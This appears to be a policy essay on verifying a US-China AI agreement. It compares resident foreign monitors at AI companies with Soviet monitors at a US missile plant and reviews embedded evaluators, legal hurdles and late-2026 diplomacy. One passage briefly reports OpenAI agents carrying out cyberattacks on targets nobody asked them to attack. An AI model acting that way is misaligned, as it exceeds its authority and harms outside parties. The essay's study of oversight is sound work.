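Even the most technical of these systems needs people at the entrance. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they touch inside. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio and sound signals. Without these measures, a technician could run a second cable around the gateway while the inspectors kept receiving valid hashes of the remaining traffic.

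Monitors at an AI data centre would have a different job from the Soviet monitors at Magna, who were looking for a banned object in the outgoing traffic and could finish inspecting a truck in minutes. The data centre monitors would mostly be protecting other instruments, and would need to follow people and small tools through the building as well as vehicles through the gate.

They would also get more confusing results. If a motor at Hercules had measured 3.68 by 1.02 metres, both sides would have known what the problem was. If the data and the hash do not match, Cankaya notes, the cause could be cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. A company has less reason to comply if it expects inspectors to excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, but inspectors would soon wreck the agreement if they treated every malfunction as a violation. The draft proposes that the two sides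 test how often equipment fails when nobody is cheating, and agree in advance on how much more the company must reveal each time an alarm remains unexplained.

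## Stationing foreign monitors at a private AI company

Monitors at a data centre's gate cannot see what a company's researchers are working on, so some people would put monitors in the offices. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies, an approach it calls Whole-Lab Inspection. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI agents could search those records and flag possible violations for the inspectors.

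The commentary argues that this needs no new technology, since most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of the jobs they run. It points to the Russians and Americans who counted warheads at each other's bases. But those inspectors came on short visits and had no right to read anyone's messages. The monitors at Magna and Votkinsk stayed for years but could not enter the plants. Whole-Lab Inspection would combine long stays with far more access than the short-term inspectors had.

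### The eight conditions at Hercules

Hercules and the US government could tolerate the Soviet monitors partly because of eight conditions, some of which would be easier for an AI company to meet than others.

| Condition at Hercules | Could an AI company have it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty behind the access | Yes, if the governments agree on one | Writing a rule that monitors can check |
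| A government escort | Partly | Dozens of escorts who understand AI research |
| A right to reject named monitors | Yes | The other side can reject people too |
| No entry to work areas | Only if the monitors learn very little | Secrets, if the company gives up the condition |
| The inspecting state pays | For housing and equipment | Staff time and lost secrets |
| An equivalent site abroad | Roughly | The side that is ahead reveals more |
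| A body for disputes | Yes | Chips standing idle while it decides |
| An end date | Yes | Monitors keep what they have learned |

Without a treaty, a company could send the monitors home at any time, so their presence would do little to reassure the rival government. The treaty would also have to state what the monitors were looking for. The INF negotiators could specify the length of a Pershing II stage, but Baker and colleagues warn that a rule about AI can be fully checkable and still miss its purpose. Even if inspectors confirmed that a model scored below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities, someone would still have to show that models below the limit are safe enough.

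An escort at Magna could see everything a monitor did with a tape measure. In an AI company's office, an escort could stop a monitor from opening a door but could not know what the monitor had understood from a whiteboard. Files are easier to control, because the company can log each one the monitor opens. Escorts would also be hard to find, because each would have to know enough about AI research to notice when a harmless-sounding question about a failed experiment was really a request for a trade secret. The company would need many of them. Escorting one monitor around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so keeping ten monitors on duty at all times would require about 42 escorts working 40 hours each.

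An AI agreement could easily borrow the INF Treaty's right to reject named monitors, but the right would work less well there. The people best able to judge whether a training run breaks the rules are also best able to copy it, so Washington would want to reject the monitors Beijing most wanted to send, and Beijing would want to do the same to Washington's. If both governments used the right freely, the posts would go to people who could not understand what they were looking at.

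The fence protected Hercules better than anything else, but an AI company that kept monitors outside its offices would make them nearly useless, because they would see only people arriving and leaving with laptops. As a compromise, monitors could use a separate room where they could see how many chips each project was using, but no code or messages. They might then spot a huge undeclared project if the company's figures were honest, but they could not tell a permitted experiment from a banned one of the same size.

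China could afford to house its monitors, since the Soviet complex in West Jordan cost only $1.6 million. The company would bear larger costs. If 5,000 employees each lost 15 minutes a week to questions and extra security, the company would lose 1,250 hours a week, the work of about 31 full-time employees. It could bill for those hours through the US government, but nobody could reliably estimate the loss if a training method reached a competitor.

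Finding an equivalent site would be simpler than in 1987, because the United States and China both have private companies working on advanced AI, but making the exchange equal would be harder. Hercules had stopped making Pershing II motors before the monitors arrived, while an AI company would still be doing the work that its monitors came to watch. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, has argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers. If they did, Chinese monitors in San Francisco would learn much more than American monitors in Shenzhen.

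Beijing might consider that fair. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. The treaty would also have to cover several companies in each country, or the banned work would move to a company without monitors.

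A commission like the one in Geneva would cost little to set up, but delays would be expensive. During the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk, the railcar waited for eight days and the factory's fines came to $27,000. The equivalent step at an AI company would be to stop a suspicious training run and save a copy of the unfinished model. If the run used 100,000 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, eight idle days would cost about $38 million. The company could reduce that by giving the chips other, permitted work, but it would still want a seat on the commission or at least a deadline for decisions, neither of which Hercules had.

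The rules could easily include an end date, but 13 years would be far too long for a technology that changes this fast. The AI Frontiers commentary doesn't propose a date, but it suggests a better basis for one. It expects human inspectors to be a temporary measure while the two countries develop technical ways to check each other's AI work, so the monitors' right to stay could expire when those tools were ready. The company would then get its offices back, but the monitors would leave with what they had learned. A Soviet monitor who had measured motors for a month, by contrast, went home with little that would still matter ten years later.

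### What a resident would notice

People who want outsiders inside AI companies mostly start by arguing that tests on finished models are inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In that incident, a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, adds that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Tests of the model alone also miss the company's monitoring and procedures, which can affect the risk as much as the model does.

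Apollo was arguing for independent evaluators, but its reasons also apply to foreign officials. The risk that the other side might cheat between visits gives a foreign government another reason to want people on site all the time. Suppose inspectors spend one week in every 13 at a company, and the company starts a banned six-week project without regard to their timetable. The project would overlap with a visit only 54 percent of the time. A company that knew the timetable could avoid the inspectors entirely. Resident monitors would be there throughout, though they might still miss the project.

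Resident monitors might also give earlier warning than any instrument. They could notice that a familiar team had moved to a locked floor, that senior researchers had stopped coming to lunch, or that one project's use of chips had doubled in a week. The main concern in the AI Frontiers commentary is AI systems that design their own successors with little human involvement, and the commentary proposes that inspectors first check the jobs using the most computing power. If such a process can speed up within weeks, quarterly visits are too infrequent to catch it in time.

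Nobody seems to have argued in detail for personal contact between monitors and staff at AI companies, but the X-ray dispute supports the idea, since men who already knew each other helped to settle the dispute quickly. An AI agreement would produce many more ambiguous findings than a missile treaty. A resident monitor who knew the engineers would have a better idea of which ones to ask, and whether an odd log entry was routine.

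Interviews would benefit from the same familiarity. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, which include interviews and whistleblower programmes but not resident monitors. They say both are relatively simple and have plenty of precedent, but they are unsure how well interviews would work against accomplices who can lie convincingly. A resident monitor who talked to the same people for months would have more chances to catch an inconsistency.

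But a resident foreign monitor would be a poor person to confide in. An American engineer who told a Chinese official about a secret project might be reporting a treaty violation or committing a crime, depending on facts the engineer could not know. The treaty would need a protected way to report suspected violations, probably to someone other than the monitors.

### What a resident could take home

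The first argument against resident monitors is the risk of theft. A monitor with physical access to the machines might find a way to copy a model's weights, which would give a rival the finished product. Companies could guard against that by keeping all storage devices out and giving monitors accounts that can't reach the weights. Methods would be much harder to protect, because a monitor could memorize them. A useful discovery may be as simple as a change in the training data or a setting that makes a large training run stable, and a rival with enough chips could try it the same week.

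*Verification for International AI Governance (2025)* treats this tension between openness and security as one of the main challenges of checking compliance with an AI agreement. Even Scher and colleagues, who advocate strict limits and whose draft treaty would give inspectors ongoing physical access to AI chips, acknowledge that among its drawbacks, the treaty might lead to leaks of sensitive information and would give up the American lead.

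The AI Frontiers commentary replies that the secrets are already easy to steal. Employees move between companies and post breakthroughs on internal chat, and foreign governments can bribe or coerce them. Hackers can get in through ordinary software or tampered hardware. The companies' warnings partly support this. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Chinese developers were staying "right on our heels" by extracting trade secrets through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

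The reply goes too far. A government that has to bribe an engineer may fail, get caught, or receive something out of date, while a monitor with a reading account could legally see the latest results every morning. Distillation also copies a model's answers but reveals much less about how its developer trained it. The commentary and Anthropic cannot both be right about how easily the companies' secrets leak, because no lead would last for 12 to 24 months if a rival could always catch up by stealing. If the commentary is right, residents would give away little that had not already leaked, but if Anthropic is right, they could give away most of what its policy is meant to protect.

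The commentary also weakens its own case when it suggests that, if one side refuses inspection, the other could slow it down by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips. An inspector who walks the floor of a data centre would be well placed to help with either. Read-only accounts would limit what the inspector could do through the company's software, but not what they could do to the hardware by hand. Hercules could let the Soviet monitors stand at the gate without worrying much about sabotage because they never came near the machines.

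Most of these objections apply to monitors inside the company, but moving the monitors outside would remove the benefits along with the risks. Nobody has yet described a position like the one beside the portal road in Utah, where a foreign monitor could check what an AI developer was doing and see almost nothing else. Network gateways and sealed test computers are attempts to create such a position, but they are not ready.

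### Offices, accounts and warrants

The Fourth Amendment problem is much harder at an AI company's office than it was at Magna. If the government required a company to let monitors walk through its private offices and read its internal messages, that would almost certainly be a search, unlike watching trucks from outside a fence. The government would need the company's consent or a law that the courts upheld.

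A company can consent to monitoring of its own premises and probably of its own work accounts, but these also contain other people's information. An AI company's computers hold its customers' conversations and documents. The company often rents chips in another company's building. Recordings of employees' screens would sometimes show a private email or a doctor's letter. A treaty could keep monitors away from customer data, but then a company could hide a banned project by labelling it as work for a customer.

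The US government also has less leverage over AI companies than it had over Hercules, because they sell to businesses and the public worldwide. Some companies would probably still agree to host monitors, either because they are concerned about the technology or to avoid something worse, but a single refusal would be enough to send the matter to court.

The law on chemical inspections covers only temporary visits, so Congress would have to pass a new law to allow continuous access. That law would be easier to defend if AI were already a closely regulated industry, and the American debate is moving toward such regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded outside evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A company already subject to these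 rules could expect less privacy, but a judge who accepted American regulators on site might still object to Chinese monitors.

The Appointments Clause would also cause more trouble. The AI Frontiers commentary compares its inspectors to a company's head of information security, who can see everything but lacks an operator's powers. But it also lets them limit how long AI agents may work alone and block the release of some models. A foreign official who could block an American product would have far more authority than a Soviet colonel with a traffic light. The plan would be legally safer if the inspectors only reported and an American agency gave the orders.

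### The outsiders already there

By late 2026, the American developer Anthropic had outside monitors working in its offices, though they were not foreign officials. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promised a team of independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reported that the evaluators would get desks and badges, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival companies, expressed support within hours. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, now had this access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto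 their conclusions.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up research and development at the company, though both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

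METR's team could see much more than the Soviet monitors at Magna, but it had far fewer guarantees. The Soviet monitors saw trucks and motors, but a treaty guaranteed their place, and they could report everything to Moscow without asking Hercules. METR saw inside the company on terms the company had set. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it had too few people and close social ties to AI company staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had.

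Gyges is right about the authority, which only a law could change, but the answer is otherwise too harsh. METR embarrassed Anthropic by announcing that most of its best evidence was missing, and a captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about that. The redactions are more discouraging for anyone hoping to place Chinese monitors at Anthropic. The company let a friendly American non-profit see the evidence but would not let competitors read it, and a monitor from Beijing would report to the government of some of those competitors.

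METR's arrangement could not simply replace foreign monitors, either. The Chinese government would receive an American organisation's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them, so it would have little reason to rely on those conclusions when deciding whether to restrain its own companies. Washington would probably not have accepted a Soviet institute's assurance about Votkinsk for the same reason.

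The UK AI Security Institute is closer to a foreign inspector, because it belongs to another state and tests American companies' models. But Britain is an ally, and the institute's testers study how models behave, while a resident monitor would check what the company was doing. The British government has also invited cooperation more than it has demanded it. In November 2026 it asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

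The work of METR and the institute shows that an AI company can let skilled outsiders study its systems and still carry on its business. But neither is a rival state's resident monitor, so their work provides almost no evidence about how the company would cope with outsiders it had good reason to fear.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

None of the international initiatives of autumn 2026 is known to include inspections at AI companies. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments. The dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions verification.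 An incident channel could be very useful in an emergency, but each government would decide for itself what to report.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The two leaders still seemed far apart, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

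The most specific result was an agreement between the leaders, reported by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Monitors at a private AI company could not check compliance, because the decisions would be made in military headquarters.

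Britain's proposal comes closest to inspection. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One of its four guardrails is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". The announcement does not include details on who would choose the experts, whether they could come from a rival country, or whether they could enter a company's offices. They might appear in the standards that the AI Security Institute has promised to publish for discussion. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan also needs the support of the United States and China.

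People outside government are trying to prepare for something more demanding. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, but conclude that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. Amodei also wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

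The United States and China could still agree to inspections. NATO offered talks on medium-range missiles in 1979, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on resident monitors eight years later. By then, the negotiators had decided which missiles to destroy, so they knew what the monitors would look for. The United States and China have not yet announced any limit on AI development for monitors to check.
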